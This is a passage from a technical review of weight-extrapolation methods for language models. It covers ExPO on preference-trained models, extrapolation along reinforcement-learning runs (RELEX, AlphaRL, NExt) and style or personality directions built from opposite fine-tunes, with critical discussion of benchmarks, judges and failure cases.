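Zheng and colleagues also applied ExPO to models trained with seven other preference methods, using one Mistral and one Llama 3 model for each method. Reward rose in thirteen of the fourteen cases, by 0.02 to 0.71. These figures are much weaker evidence than the table because the researchers selected α using the same kind of reward score, and a gain of 0.02 is almost uninformative. The larger gains are harder to dismiss. R-DPO, one of the seven methods, is a version of DPO designed to separate length from quality, and its models still gained 0.20 and 0.39.

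### How far the judges can be trusted

The AlpacaEval results do fairly well by the standard for a real gain set out earlier. The benchmark was not used to train the update or select α, and a search over five values leaves little room to exploit quirks in the reward model. The length-controlled win rate addresses the most obvious confound, response length. All twelve models' scores rose, which would be very unlikely if ExPO made no difference to the judge, although several of the models come from the same families and so aren't independent tests.

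It is less certain that the judge's preferences match people's. The models in the Zephyr experiments were trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, and versions of GPT-4 judged both benchmarks. Extrapolation could have moved those models further toward GPT-4's preferences, including ones that human readers don't share. The length correction removes one known bias but leaves any others, such as a bias toward a certain tone or layout. Human ratings of the original and extrapolated answers would resolve much of this uncertainty, but the evaluation used only automatic judges.

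The comparison with full training is also slightly uneven, because ExPO had an extra reward model and 1,000 extra instructions that the fully trained baseline lacked. This probably matters little, because ExPO used them only to choose a single number, and the fully trained model also gained 2.8 length-controlled points from ExPO.

A larger limitation is that the models date from 2023 and 2024, and many had received only brief preference training, which is when we would expect a gain from the worked example. Zheng and colleagues also interpret their results as a sign that existing models had not been trained to saturation. Their experiments with extra epochs suggest that the gain may shrink or disappear for models with longer and more elaborate training after SFT, but we can't tell from the twelve models whether it does.

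### Losses on other abilities

Preference training often makes a model somewhat worse at tasks that the preferences didn't cover, which is called the alignment tax. ExPO amplifies the whole update, and Zheng and colleagues found that in most cases it also amplified the tax on six tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. In the Zephyr runs, DPO had raised scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and lowered them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. ExPO increased both changes. The additional losses were usually smaller for the twelve released models. Part of the apparent tax may arise because the tests format their prompts differently from the chats on which the models trained.

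This is a mild form of one-term over-optimization, since preference scores rise while mathematics scores fall. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar case within MT-Bench. It tests a related method, which also lets a user set alignment strength above 1, on Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Answers to the first question in each conversation scored 8.56 at a strength of 1 and 8.51 at a strength of 2. Answers to the follow-up question fell from 7.39 to 7.06, below the SFT model's 7.20. An extra epoch of SFT on multi-turn conversations improved the follow-up scores, which supports the view that preference training had eroded this skill. Zheng and colleagues report one MT-Bench score per model, so their averages could hide a loss confined to later turns.

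### Pairs of checkpoints that fail

ExPO usually failed when Zheng and colleagues extrapolated from the pretrained model through the SFT model. Alignment did not improve, and some of the extrapolated models collapsed. They had trouble producing the token that ends a response, or inserted formatting tokens where none belonged. Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that SFT uses higher learning rates and more steps, and teaches the model a new chat format. For Zephyr, a tenth of the SFT update is almost three times as large as the entire DPO update, so even α = 0.1 is a big step.

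ExPO can also fail on a model that has had too much ordinary preference training. Storm-7B had gone through three rounds of iterative DPO, and ExPO at α = 0.1 caused severe collapse. Zheng and colleagues suspect that Storm-7B had overfitted to the reward model used in its training. This is a single case, but it is directly relevant to whether ExPO suits heavily trained models. Pairs of models with different pretraining are even less promising, because they lack the shared arrangement of weights that makes mixing work.

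Lin, Xu and colleagues (*Extrapolation Merging*, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about extrapolating along the line from a pretrained model to an SFT model. They fine-tuned four pretrained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 52,000 instructions with GPT-4 responses, kept two checkpoints of each, and extrapolated with α between 0.1 and 0.5. The average benchmark score rose for seven of the eight checkpoints.

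Most of that rise came from a few large jumps. The average for the first Qwen2-7B checkpoint rose from 67.6 to 70.9, entirely because its GSM8K score rose from 41.6 to 58.3. Its scores on two other tests fell slightly. One Qwen1.5-14B checkpoint gained almost 13 points on a collection of Chinese university entrance questions but lost 3.7 on the HumanEval coding problems. For Llama 3 8B, HumanEval accounted for almost all of the improvement in the average. Lin and colleagues used the same benchmarks to choose the checkpoints and α and to report the results. The gains therefore don't meet the standard of being measured on tests that played no part in selection, although selection alone is unlikely to explain a jump of 17 points.

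The two groups' findings may be compatible. Zheng and colleagues looked for better chat responses, so a model that couldn't end its answer had failed. Lin and colleagues used tests with definite answers, where a model may give the correct answer before its output goes wrong. The SFT updates may also have differed in size.

Lin and colleagues also found that when training makes a model worse at a task, extrapolation amplifies the damage. In most of their tests, the score first rose with α and then fell, much as Wang and colleagues observed on a reinforcement-learning run. But gemma-2-2b-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, was worse than its pretrained version on GSM8K and on a second set of coding problems, and its score on both fell at every step beyond the trained model. The linear formula predicts this, because ω(θ₁) − ω(θ₀) is negative when training lowers the score.

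Their proposed remedy is to extrapolate both checkpoints of a model and then average the results. This raised the overall score 0.5 to 3.2 points above that of the better SFT checkpoint and recovered some of the losses on individual tests. It did not reverse the general decline on multiple-choice questions, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the conversational style of the fine-tuning data.

### EpiCoDe and tests with right answers

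In *EpiCoDe*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided most of the problems with automatic judges by scoring models on the share of correct answers, which long or agreeable responses do not improve. They fine-tuned four chat models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on Chinese legal questions, school mathematics and logical reasoning. They then extrapolated from the checkpoint after one epoch through the checkpoint after two. They chose the coefficients on separate validation questions and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

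Extrapolation alone raised average accuracy by 0.68 to 1.09 points, depending on the model. It helped in all 30 runs with Llama-3.2-3B and in 24 of 30 with each of the other three models. One model's average in mathematics fell by 0.17 points. These effects are small compared with the AlpacaEval results, but they are better evidence of a real gain because they come from repeated runs and a measure that doesn't use a judge. However, they are evidence about fine-tuning on scarce data, not about preferences. The baselines also leave out a third epoch of training, the obvious alternative for anyone who already has the data.

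The gains came mostly on harder questions. Tao and colleagues divided the legal questions into three groups by the length of the fine-tuned model's answer, assuming that harder questions need longer reasoning. For three of the models, extrapolation added 1.0 to 1.7 points in the group with the longest answers and almost nothing in the group with the shortest. Llama-3.2-3B, whose earlier training included little Chinese text, improved by similar amounts in all three groups.

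EpiCoDe then adds a second extrapolation, in the output scores. At each token, it subtracts the ordinary fine-tuned model's scores from the extrapolated model's scores, then adds s times the difference to the extrapolated model's scores. This is a form of contrastive decoding, which compares a stronger model with a weaker one to cancel their shared mistakes. The combination raised average accuracy by 1.0 to 3.9 points over fine-tuning and failed to help in only 3 of 120 runs.

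The reasoning behind it also says something about extrapolating weights. Suppose the stronger model's score for a token is wrong by e, and the weaker model makes the same mistake in a larger form, ke, with k above 1. The combined score is then wrong by

(1+s)e − ske = [1 − s(k−1)]e.

With k = 1.5 and s = 0.5, a quarter of the error disappears. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the subtraction increases the error. For errors with variances of ε² and k²ε², the combined variance is (1+s)²ε² + s²k²ε², about 2.8 times the stronger model's variance for the same k and s. Consistent with this, Tao and colleagues got the best results by comparing the extrapolated model with its nearest neighbour, the fully fine-tuned checkpoint. When they used the original chat model as the weaker model, accuracy was often lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

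To a first approximation, extrapolating the weights combines the output scores of two checkpoints in the same way, with α in place of s. Mistakes that training was reducing have k above 1, and extrapolating reduces them further. Habits that training was introducing, such as needless length, are weaker in the earlier checkpoint, so their k is below 1 and extrapolating strengthens them.

### More than one coefficient

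ExPO multiplies the update to every weight by the same α. Zheng and colleagues suggest that different parts of the network may need different values of α, and that information from the optimizer late in training could help set them automatically.

*Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) restricts preference training to one new layer, which is inserted before the existing ones and initially set to pass its input through unchanged. The model then processes each input twice, once with the new layer and once without it, and a coefficient λ combines the two sets of output scores. Values of λ outside the usual range clearly extrapolate alignment strength. Because λ acts on outputs, a user can change it between requests without building another set of weights, but each request requires running both paths.

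*PEO* (2025) gives each reward its own coefficient. It starts with one specialist per objective, all sharing a reference model, and mixes them into a generalist as *Rewarded soups* does. It then adds φᵢΔᵢ for each specialist i, where Δᵢ is that specialist's update and φᵢ is its extrapolation weight. The coefficients on the updates no longer have to sum to one, so the result can leave the line through the specialists.

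The two-reward example shows why this could help. Its specialists stopped at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so an equal mix lies at (0.5, 0.5), where both rewards are −2.5. Adding another half of each update moves the model to (1, 1), where both rewards are −2. This is the best point for an equal mix of the two rewards. The line through the specialists doesn't reach it, because x + y equals 1 everywhere on that line. The improvement again depends on the specialists stopping short of their own peaks. If they had trained all the way to (2, 0) and (0, 2), an equal mix would already lie at (1, 1), and the same extrapolation would move the model to (2, 2), where both rewards fall to −4.

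## Extrapolating along a reinforcement-learning run

Most of the evidence for ExPO comes from automatic judges. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) allows a stricter test, because a program rather than a judge checks each answer. Developers can also compare a forecast from early checkpoints with the later checkpoints of the same run. An accurate forecast would save a lot of computing. Wang and colleagues estimate that each of their RLVR runs took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

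### How RLVR trains a model

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

If two of eight solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right solutions and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the problem provides no signal.

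Every token in a solution receives the same advantage. Training therefore penalizes a sound step if the solution later goes wrong and rewards a mistake if the model later recovers. These errors tend to cancel over many samples, but they make each update very noisy.

### Nearly straight paths

Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each weight's value over the training steps, leaving out weights that never changed. They measured the fit with R², the share of a weight's variation that the line accounts for. Across twelve RLVR configurations, covering models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three training algorithms, the median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87. In every configuration, at least 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7.

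An SFT run had a median R² of only 0.43, but it used a different model and dataset, and a learning rate a thousand times higher than most of the RLVR runs, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. A weight that moved at random would also have an R² of about 0.4 on average, because a random walk usually ends some distance from where it began. The RLVR figures are well above that, which suggests a steady drift, though an R² of 0.7 still leaves room for considerable random movement.

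The models' outputs also changed almost linearly. On a fixed set of solutions written by the starting model, the probabilities of words such as "wait" and "but", which often introduce a correction, rose steadily during training.

The paths stayed fairly linear even when weights changed more than they usually do in RLVR, so small changes alone don't explain the linearity. Weights that moved by more than 5% had an average R² above 0.7, as did weights in a run with ten times the usual learning rate. The linearity also survived a switch from AdamW, whose momentum averages recent updates and could smooth the path, to plain gradient descent without momentum. It didn't depend on SFT before reinforcement learning either, since a run that started directly from a pretrained model had the highest median R² of all.

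Wang and colleagues instead attribute the linearity to noise in the training signal. When credit for individual tokens is unreliable, noise obscures rare patterns, while patterns common to many successful solutions keep pushing the weights in the same direction. To test this, they added noise to SFT by reversing the sign of the loss on randomly chosen tokens. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell when they added still more noise. Noise seems to contribute, but adding it closed only about half the gap between SFT and the least linear RLVR run. Making RLVR less noisy would have been a more direct test, but they considered it too expensive.

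They also give a mathematical argument. Let p be the share of solutions that are right, and let v be the average gradient of the log-probability of a right solution, measured at the start of training. The standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1−p)). If the weights stay close to their starting values, the average GRPO gradient is approximately

[p/√(p(1−p))] v = √(p/(1−p)) v.

The average gradient always points along v, but its size changes with p, from 0.5v at p = 0.2 to 2v at p = 0.8. The model should therefore move in a straight line, though not at a constant speed. This argument ignores noise in the gradient. It also assumes that the model stays near its starting point, which is close to the explanation that the experiments with larger changes were meant to rule out. The causes of the linearity are therefore less certain than the linearity itself.

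### Rising and falling accuracy

The main extrapolation experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and a mathematics training run called DeepScaleR. Wang and colleagues tested the results on AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, averaging accuracy over 64 attempts at each problem. On the line from step 0 through step 300, accuracy rose until about step 900 (λ = 3) and then declined.

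Their explanation is that two checkpoints give an imperfect estimate of the direction of training, and extrapolation multiplies the error. If the resulting loss of accuracy grows with the square of the error, it eventually outweighs the gain from moving in the right direction. Accuracy would then rise and then fall even if the true path were straight.

They recommend pairing the latest checkpoint with one from about 20% to 30% of the way through the available training, after the unstable opening phase. The best λ varies with the task, so a developer needs a validation set to choose it.

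A higher learning rate also moves the weights faster, but a tenfold increase cut AIME24 accuracy from 0.42 to 0.32. Individual gradients had a correlation below 0.03 with the main direction of training, so larger steps mostly amplify noise. Extrapolation multiplies the total weight change from many ordinary steps, after much of the noise has cancelled.

### Returning to real training

Wang and colleagues alternate extrapolation with real training to limit the errors. They train the model for m steps, then apply the average of those steps n more times without computing gradients. Each extrapolation ends at λ = 1 + n/m on the line through the start and end of the latest training segment. The next m training steps provide a new direction and can correct mistakes.

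With m = 20 and n = 100, each jump reaches λ = 6. The model passed 0.38 on AIME24 after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 for standard training, a reported speedup of 6.1×. Replacing 120 steps with 20 could speed up training by at most about 6× if projected steps were as good as real ones, so up to this accuracy the projection worked about as well as training.

The saving was smaller at a higher target. Reaching 0.40 took 900 real steps with m = n = 100, a speedup of 1.6×, whereas perfect projection would have given about 2×. Both figures are based on training steps and exclude the work of finding a suitable schedule.

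The method also outperformed standard training after the same number of real steps. The table gives accuracy in percent. The average covers three mathematics benchmarks and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.

| Real steps | AIME24, standard | AIME24, with projection | Average, standard | Average, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 31.7 | 33.2 | 42.1 | 43.8 |
| 400 | 33.9 | 36.7 | 43.5 | 45.6 |
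| 800 | 34.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 | 46.6 |
| 1,200 | 38.3 | 41.2 | 45.9 | 46.8 |

All three mathematics scores improved at every budget. LiveCodeBench rose at two budgets and fell at the other two, so the evidence for faster learning is much stronger for mathematics than for coding.

### RELEX: fitting the whole early path

A line through two checkpoints includes whatever noise each of them happens to contain. RELEX, the method in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, reduces this problem by using every checkpoint from the early part of a run. It treats each weight matrix separately:

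1. Subtract the matrix's starting values W₀ from its values at each observed step, and write each difference as one long row of numbers.
2. Stack the rows and find the single direction v that best fits them all, using singular value decomposition (SVD). This is a rank-1 fit, in which the matrix moves along one fixed pattern and only the amount changes.
3. Measure the amount, c, at each observed step, and fit the straight line c(t) = at + b.
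4. Predict the matrix at a later step T as W₀ + (aT + b)v.

If a matrix has only two weights, and the first grows by 1 per step while the second only fluctuates, their total changes after steps 1, 2 and 3 might be (1, −0.2), (2, −0.1) and (3, 0.3). A line from the start through the last checkpoint predicts a change of (10, 1) at step 10, because it extends the latest fluctuation as if it were a trend. RELEX predicts about (10.1, 0.4), which removes more than half of the spurious change in the second weight.

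*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* tests this on three Qwen models. Each model was trained with GRPO for 500 steps on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and performance had levelled off by the end. RELEX used the first 15% of the run for the two smaller models and the first 20% for the largest. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH before the slash and average accuracy across MATH and five other mathematics benchmarks after it.

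| Model | Before RLVR | Line through two checkpoints | RELEX | Full RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 / 19.1 | 70.4 / 28.3 | 71.6 / 30.0 | 71.5 / 28.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 / 26.2 | 82.8 / 40.3 | 85.6 / 43.0 | 85.5 / 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 / 30.8 | 87.2 / 43.7 | 87.4 / 46.2 | 88.5 / 47.1 |

RELEX roughly matched the full run and did better than the two-checkpoint line in all six comparisons. But much of the improvement came early in training. For the smallest model, forecasting step 100 from the first 75 steps already gave a MATH score of 67.8, which is 84% of the way from the starting score to the full run's. Forecasting another 400 steps added only 3.8 points.

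The choice of observation window also makes the results look slightly better. Among windows of 50, 75, 100 and 125 steps, the 75-step window gave the two smaller models their highest MATH scores at step 500, and their headline figures use that window. Scores with the other windows were 0.6 to 1.9 points lower. These differences are small compared with the total gain from RLVR, but much larger than the 0.1-point leads over full training.

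Further from the observed steps, the choice of window matters much more. These are the MATH scores at distant target steps:

| Model | Steps observed | Step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 125 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 125 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50 | 84.7 | 57.4 | 22.7 |
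| Qwen3-8B-Base | 125 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 85.6 |

According to the abstract, improvement continues at up to 20 times the observed window, as when step 1,000 is forecast from 50 steps. But in the table, all three of those forecasts do worse at step 1,000 than at step 500, and the largest model falls far below its score before RLVR. A longer window usually improved results for that model but worsened them for the 4-billion-parameter one.

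More flexible curves did not reliably improve accuracy. Replacing the straight line for c(t) with a cubic polynomial cut the smallest model's accuracy to 0.1% at step 500. A small neural network reached 72.1%, slightly above the straight line's 71.6%, but had no consistent advantage at earlier steps. Fitting five or ten directions instead of one lowered accuracy by about a point.

RELEX also forecasts the weights themselves poorly. For the smallest model at step 500, the predicted change from the starting weights was on average 2.7 times as large as the real change. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was only 0.35. If these averages applied to a single matrix, the prediction would contain about 95% of the real change (2.7 × 0.35), plus a perpendicular movement 2.5 times as long as the real change. The extra movement evidently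 did little harm to mathematical accuracy at that distance. Two models with the same score can therefore have very different weights, and perhaps differ in behaviour that the benchmarks don't measure.

### AlphaRL and a dispute over linearity

An earlier method, AlphaRL, takes one checkpoint at a time and approximates the update to each weight matrix by a rank-1 matrix, which is the product of one column and one row (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025, *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*). RELEX instead makes a rank-1 approximation of each weight matrix's path through time, and its direction v can be any matrix.

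When rescaled to the size of the original update, this simplified update alone preserved about 99% of RLVR models' accuracy on average. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) likewise reports that adding further components makes almost no difference. The same simplification preserved 62% of a DPO model's accuracy on MATH-500 and only 2.5% of an SFT model's. AlphaRL may therefore be a poor fit for the preference updates that ExPO amplifies.

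Cai and colleagues predict a later model by fitting a linear relation between the column vectors of early checkpoints and those checkpoints' accuracy on MATH-500, measured as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy. They then set the target share to 1 and solve for the vector that should produce it. This appears to require the fully trained model's accuracy, which a developer who wants to skip the full run doesn't know.

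Using only the first 40% of training on Qwen3-8B-Base, AlphaRL raised the average score over six benchmarks from 46.3 to 53.3 for one RLVR algorithm, compared with 53.4 for full training. For GRPO, the average rose from 45.3 to 49.4, compared with 51.5 for full training. The reported 2.5× speedup comes from skipping the other 60% of the steps. AlphaRL reportedly keeps more than 96% of full performance, but most of this does not come from extrapolation, because the models at 40% of training already had 87% to 91%.

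In *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) dispute the linearity that these methods assume. They fitted straight lines to the column-and-row approximations from ten checkpoints and used the lines to predict the next five. For more than half of the updates, R² was below zero, meaning the line predicted the later values worse than their own average would have.

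This doesn't directly contradict the high R² values from Wang and colleagues, who measured each line's fit on the same run they fitted it to. A line can describe a long run well and still predict a short, unseen stretch poorly, because the noise there may be larger than the trend. But the prediction test is more relevant to extrapolation.

Chen and colleagues also compared methods after 250 real training steps on four Qwen models. AlphaRL scored below ordinary GRPO on three models and above it on one. RL-Extra, which extrapolates all the weights linearly, was within half a point of GRPO on every model. Their own method, NExt, did better, scoring 0.2 to 0.6 points above GRPO trained for 400 steps. NExt trains for 150 steps, uses a small neural network to predict the next change in the weights, adds 1.5 times that prediction, and then trains for another 100 steps. Part of its success may come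 from those last 100 steps, which can correct a bad extrapolation, as in the alternating schedule.

### Cheaper training or a better model

The evidence indicates that extrapolation can roughly match longer training with less compute. Several groups found such savings on models of up to 14 billion parameters, using benchmarks with checkable answers. The size of the saving is less certain. It depends on the target accuracy, the schedule and the window, and plain linear methods did poorly in the comparison by Chen and colleagues.

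The claim that extrapolation exceeds what training can reach has much less support. The best case in the RELEX results is the smallest model, which averaged 1.6 points above full training. Most of that lead came from competitions with about 30 problems each and eight attempts per problem. On one of them, RELEX raised accuracy from 0.4% to 2.1%, or from one correct answer to about five. The largest model scored 0.9 points below full training.

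The equal-budget results from Wang and colleagues don't settle the matter either, because standard training was still improving at 1,200 steps. The best AIME24 score with projection was 0.412, and they report 0.419 for standard training in a separate comparison. If a run becomes unstable near the end, its final checkpoint may also be worse than the best that training could achieve. When Wang and colleagues extrapolated next-token scores instead of weights, they beat standard training by 4.2% on average, which they attribute partly to avoiding this late instability.

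In a more direct test, Cai and colleagues multiplied the simplified update of a fully trained model by different factors. Accuracy peaked at a factor of about 0.7, and factors above 1 brought no further gain. They do report one large exception. A model trained by playing a simple form of poker against itself scored 77% on MATH-500 at the end of training, while AlphaRL reached 81% from 60% of the run. However, mathematics was not the training task, so the model's mathematics score need not have been highest at the end of the run.

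The two-reward example suggests why extrapolating past the end of these runs should rarely bring large gains. Extrapolation helped in that example because the KL penalty had stopped training short of the reward's peak. Wang and colleagues used no KL penalty, while the RELEX runs used a very weak one and continued until performance levelled off. The final checkpoint of such a run has much less room to improve than an early one.

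### What a checked answer leaves open

Checking the final answer removes the judge's taste from the score but doesn't check the reasoning. A solution can contain an error and still reach the right number, and training then reinforces the error. Similarly, a program can pass weak tests without being correct. Extrapolation strengthens whatever raised the reward, sound or not. Accuracy also doesn't measure length, so a gain that requires twice as many tokens counts in full even though the model costs more to use.

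Average accuracy can also rise without the model solving any new problems, for example if it used to solve a problem in two attempts out of ten and now solves it in eight. Wang and colleagues think their results favour the view that RLVR mostly amplifies reasoning the starting model could already produce. If so, extrapolating further along the line should make existing skills more reliable, but there is little reason to expect new ones. Testing this would require counting the problems the extrapolated model solves at least once in many attempts.

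These experiments also mostly don't test the trade-off between rewards. Their main benchmarks measure mathematics and, in some cases, coding or science, so an extrapolated model could become less helpful in conversation or less willing to refuse dangerous requests without any change in its score. The large extra movement in RELEX's weights makes this worth checking. It is also unclear whether weights follow linear paths in RLHF, where the rewards are learned.

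## Style and behaviour directions from opposite fine-tunes

In the experiments so far, λ has mostly set how much of an improvement a model receives. It can also control a trait such as formality, where neither end is better. On the line through an informal fine-tune (λ = 0) and a formal one (λ = 1), λ = 1.5 should give text more formal than the formal model's, and λ = −0.5 should give text more informal than the informal model's.

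The method builds on *Editing models with task arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2023), which proposed adding a fine-tuning update to a model to give it a behaviour and subtracting the update to remove that behaviour. A developer could therefore try to make a model informal by subtracting the formal update alone. Training an opposite model requires a second run, but it helps separate the trait from everything else the model learned in fine-tuning.

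### The shared part and the contrast

Call the informal update u_A and the formal one u_B. Half their sum, c, is what the two runs have in common, and half their difference, d, is the contrast between them. The line through the two models is then

θ(λ) = θ₀ + c + (2λ−1)d.

As before, only the contrast grows as λ increases. Its strength is 1 at λ = 1, 2 at λ = 1.5 and 3 at λ = 2. On ExPO's line, λ = 2 only doubles the update, so the same λ can be a larger step here.

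Opposite training data does not produce opposite updates. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, the journal version of the style study mentioned earlier, compared ten updates from five pairs of opposite styles. Most were nearly perpendicular to each other. The two updates in a pair were usually more alike than updates from different pairs, probably because they came from similar datasets. If two perpendicular updates have equal length, the model halfway between them is 0.71 of that length from the pretrained model, the model at λ = 2 is 2.2 lengths away, and the model at λ = 3 is 3.6 lengths away.

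The contrast also includes any other difference between the two datasets. For the simplicity direction, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis trained one model on TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories, and the other on chapters of novels. A large λ gives the model more of whatever distinguishes the stories from the novels, including their subject matter as well as their simple language.

### Low-rank adapters

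Storing ten full copies of a large model is expensive, so the style study used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to each chosen weight matrix:

W = W₀ + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their shared inner dimension is the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, which the style study used, B and A together hold about 262,000, or 1.6% as many.

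Extrapolation has to act on the products BA. At λ = 2, the correct update is 2B₊A₊ − B₋A₋, where the subscripts mark the two styles. Extrapolating the factors separately would give (2B₊ − B₋)(2A₊ − A₋), which contains 4B₊A₊ instead of 2B₊A₊, adds B₋A₋ instead of subtracting it, and includes two cross terms that neither training run produced.

### How far five styles stretched

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, separately toward each end of simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humour. Each pair of opposite fine-tunes defined a line in weight space. They gave each model on these lines 1,000 story prompts and collected three continuations per prompt. For each style, a classifier scored the text from 0 to 1, where 1 meant simple, formal, polite, positive or humorous.

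They tracked fluency with perplexity. For a text of N tokens, a model's perplexity is

exp[−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎)],

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. The interpolated style models averaged about 4.9 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

Between the endpoints, the scores for politeness, formality and simplicity rose in nearly straight lines, while those for sentiment and humour flattened near the ends. Past the endpoints, many scores continued to change predictably down to about λ = −1 and up to about λ = 2. Beyond that range, perplexity climbed sharply and the scores became erratic. The variety of the generated text, measured by the share of distinct word sequences, stayed close to normal within the same range and became unstable outside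 it.

The models degraded severely past the limits. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis plotted perplexity between λ = −3 and 4 on a logarithmic axis running to 10¹⁷. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random would give a perplexity of 32,000. Models far above that figure do worse than random guessing because they give the correct next token almost no probability.

The limits apply to one model, one training recipe and one style at a time. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis repeated the interpolation experiments on four other models but left extrapolation along several styles at once to future work. The limits also depend on how far apart the two specialists' weights are. Longer training would probably separate them further, so the same λ would be a larger step.

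### Why a style score needs a fluency score

A style classifier can't reliably recognize broken text, because its training examples are all fluent and it has to assign every input, including gibberish, to one side or the other. For example, a simple sentiment classifier might add 2 for each positive word, subtract 2 for each negative word and convert the total into a probability. A sensible review with three positive words and one negative word would score 0.98, while the word "wonderful" repeated ten times would score almost exactly 1. A modern classifier also takes word order into account, but nothing in its training requires it to penalize repetition.

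A rising score could therefore mean that the style is getting stronger or that the model is repeating words that suit it. Once the text breaks down completely, the score depends on whichever fragments remain, which would explain the erratic values. When the score is already close to 1, a stronger style can't raise it much. Plotting perplexity and variety at the same values of λ can distinguish some of these cases.

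The classifiers in the style study were trained on held-out parts of the same datasets used to train the language models, so the simplicity classifier may also give higher scores to text about the subjects of children's stories. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that the text became simpler, even where the text is fluent.

Fluency measures have biases too. A model trained on chatty text may predict encyclopedia articles less well and still write good informal prose. Perplexity computed by a second model has a related problem. When Rofin and colleagues shifted the pretrained model's weights along the difference between the positive-review and negative-review specialists, its text had lower perplexity than text from models on the line through the specialists. They warn that this does not show better writing, because a general-purpose model predicts generic text more easily than film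 reviews.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) offers a stricter way to read the two measures together. It studies activation steering, which changes a network's internal signals during text generation without changing its weights. The procedure sets a target coherence, then searches for the steering strength that reaches it by repeatedly halving an interval that starts as 0 to 10. It estimates the trait's strength at the target from the nearest measurements above and below. If the trait scored 60 at a coherence of 82 and 70 at a coherence of 78, the estimate for a target of 80 would be 65. Comparing methods at equal coherence would also suit weight extrapolation, where a method can otherwise score higher on the trait by damaging the text more.

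### Sentiment in GPT-2

Rofin and colleagues had already extrapolated weights beyond both of their film-review specialists in 2022. Models on the line through the two specialists generated 25 continuations of at most 30 tokens for each prompt. Positive sentiment kept rising beyond λ = 1, while perplexity and a grammar score stayed steady.

This is better evidence than the later style study in one respect, because the sentiment classifier was trained on tweets and so was less likely to give high scores for quirks of the film reviews. But a model that loops or fails to stop may still look normal over 30 tokens, which is only a sentence or two.

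They also built about 400 models by giving the two updates separate coefficients between −4 and 4. Perplexity stayed low and flat near the line where the coefficients add up to zero, so that the model receives the contrast d but none of the shared part c. This may partly reflect the bias toward generic text, but it suggests that a developer who wants only the trait could drop the shared part. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, do this by extracting the difference between models trained on contrasting styles and adding it to a base model at a chosen strength.

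### Personality beyond the trained strength

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, extended the method from writing style to behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to show high or low levels of each Big Five personality trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), using 10,000 dialogues for each of the ten conditions. They multiplied each update by factors from 0.1 to 2.0 and added it to the original model. This gives ten separate lines from the base model, like ExPO's, rather than five lines through pairs of opposites.

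Each model answered 44 personality questionnaire items in the form of an interview, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5. Its scores correlated at 0.92 with human ratings on a sample of 400 answers. On the Llama model, trait scores correlated above 0.9 with the multiplier, and the traits continued to strengthen as the multiplier rose past 1. With the low-agreeableness update at its trained strength, the model wrote that it cared only about people who could help it reach its goal. At double strength, it called the reader a pawn to use and then throw away.

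Multipliers past 1 changed the scores little because the scale had little room left. The two agreeableness models scored 1.33 and 4.69 at trained strength, and scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 across all multipliers. The high-openness model already scored 5.0 at trained strength, so its score could not rise any further.

AlpacaEval scores stayed stable for single updates up to a multiplier of 2.0, which suggests that the exaggerated personalities did not come from broken text. There is less evidence about other abilities. On GSM8K mathematics problems, Sun and colleagues compared internal activations rather than accuracy, and found little difference between the base model and the models at trained strength.

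Subtraction worked much less well. The table gives the Llama model's questionnaire scores after adding or subtracting each update at its trained strength.

| Trait | Base model | Add high | Add low | Subtract high | Subtract low |
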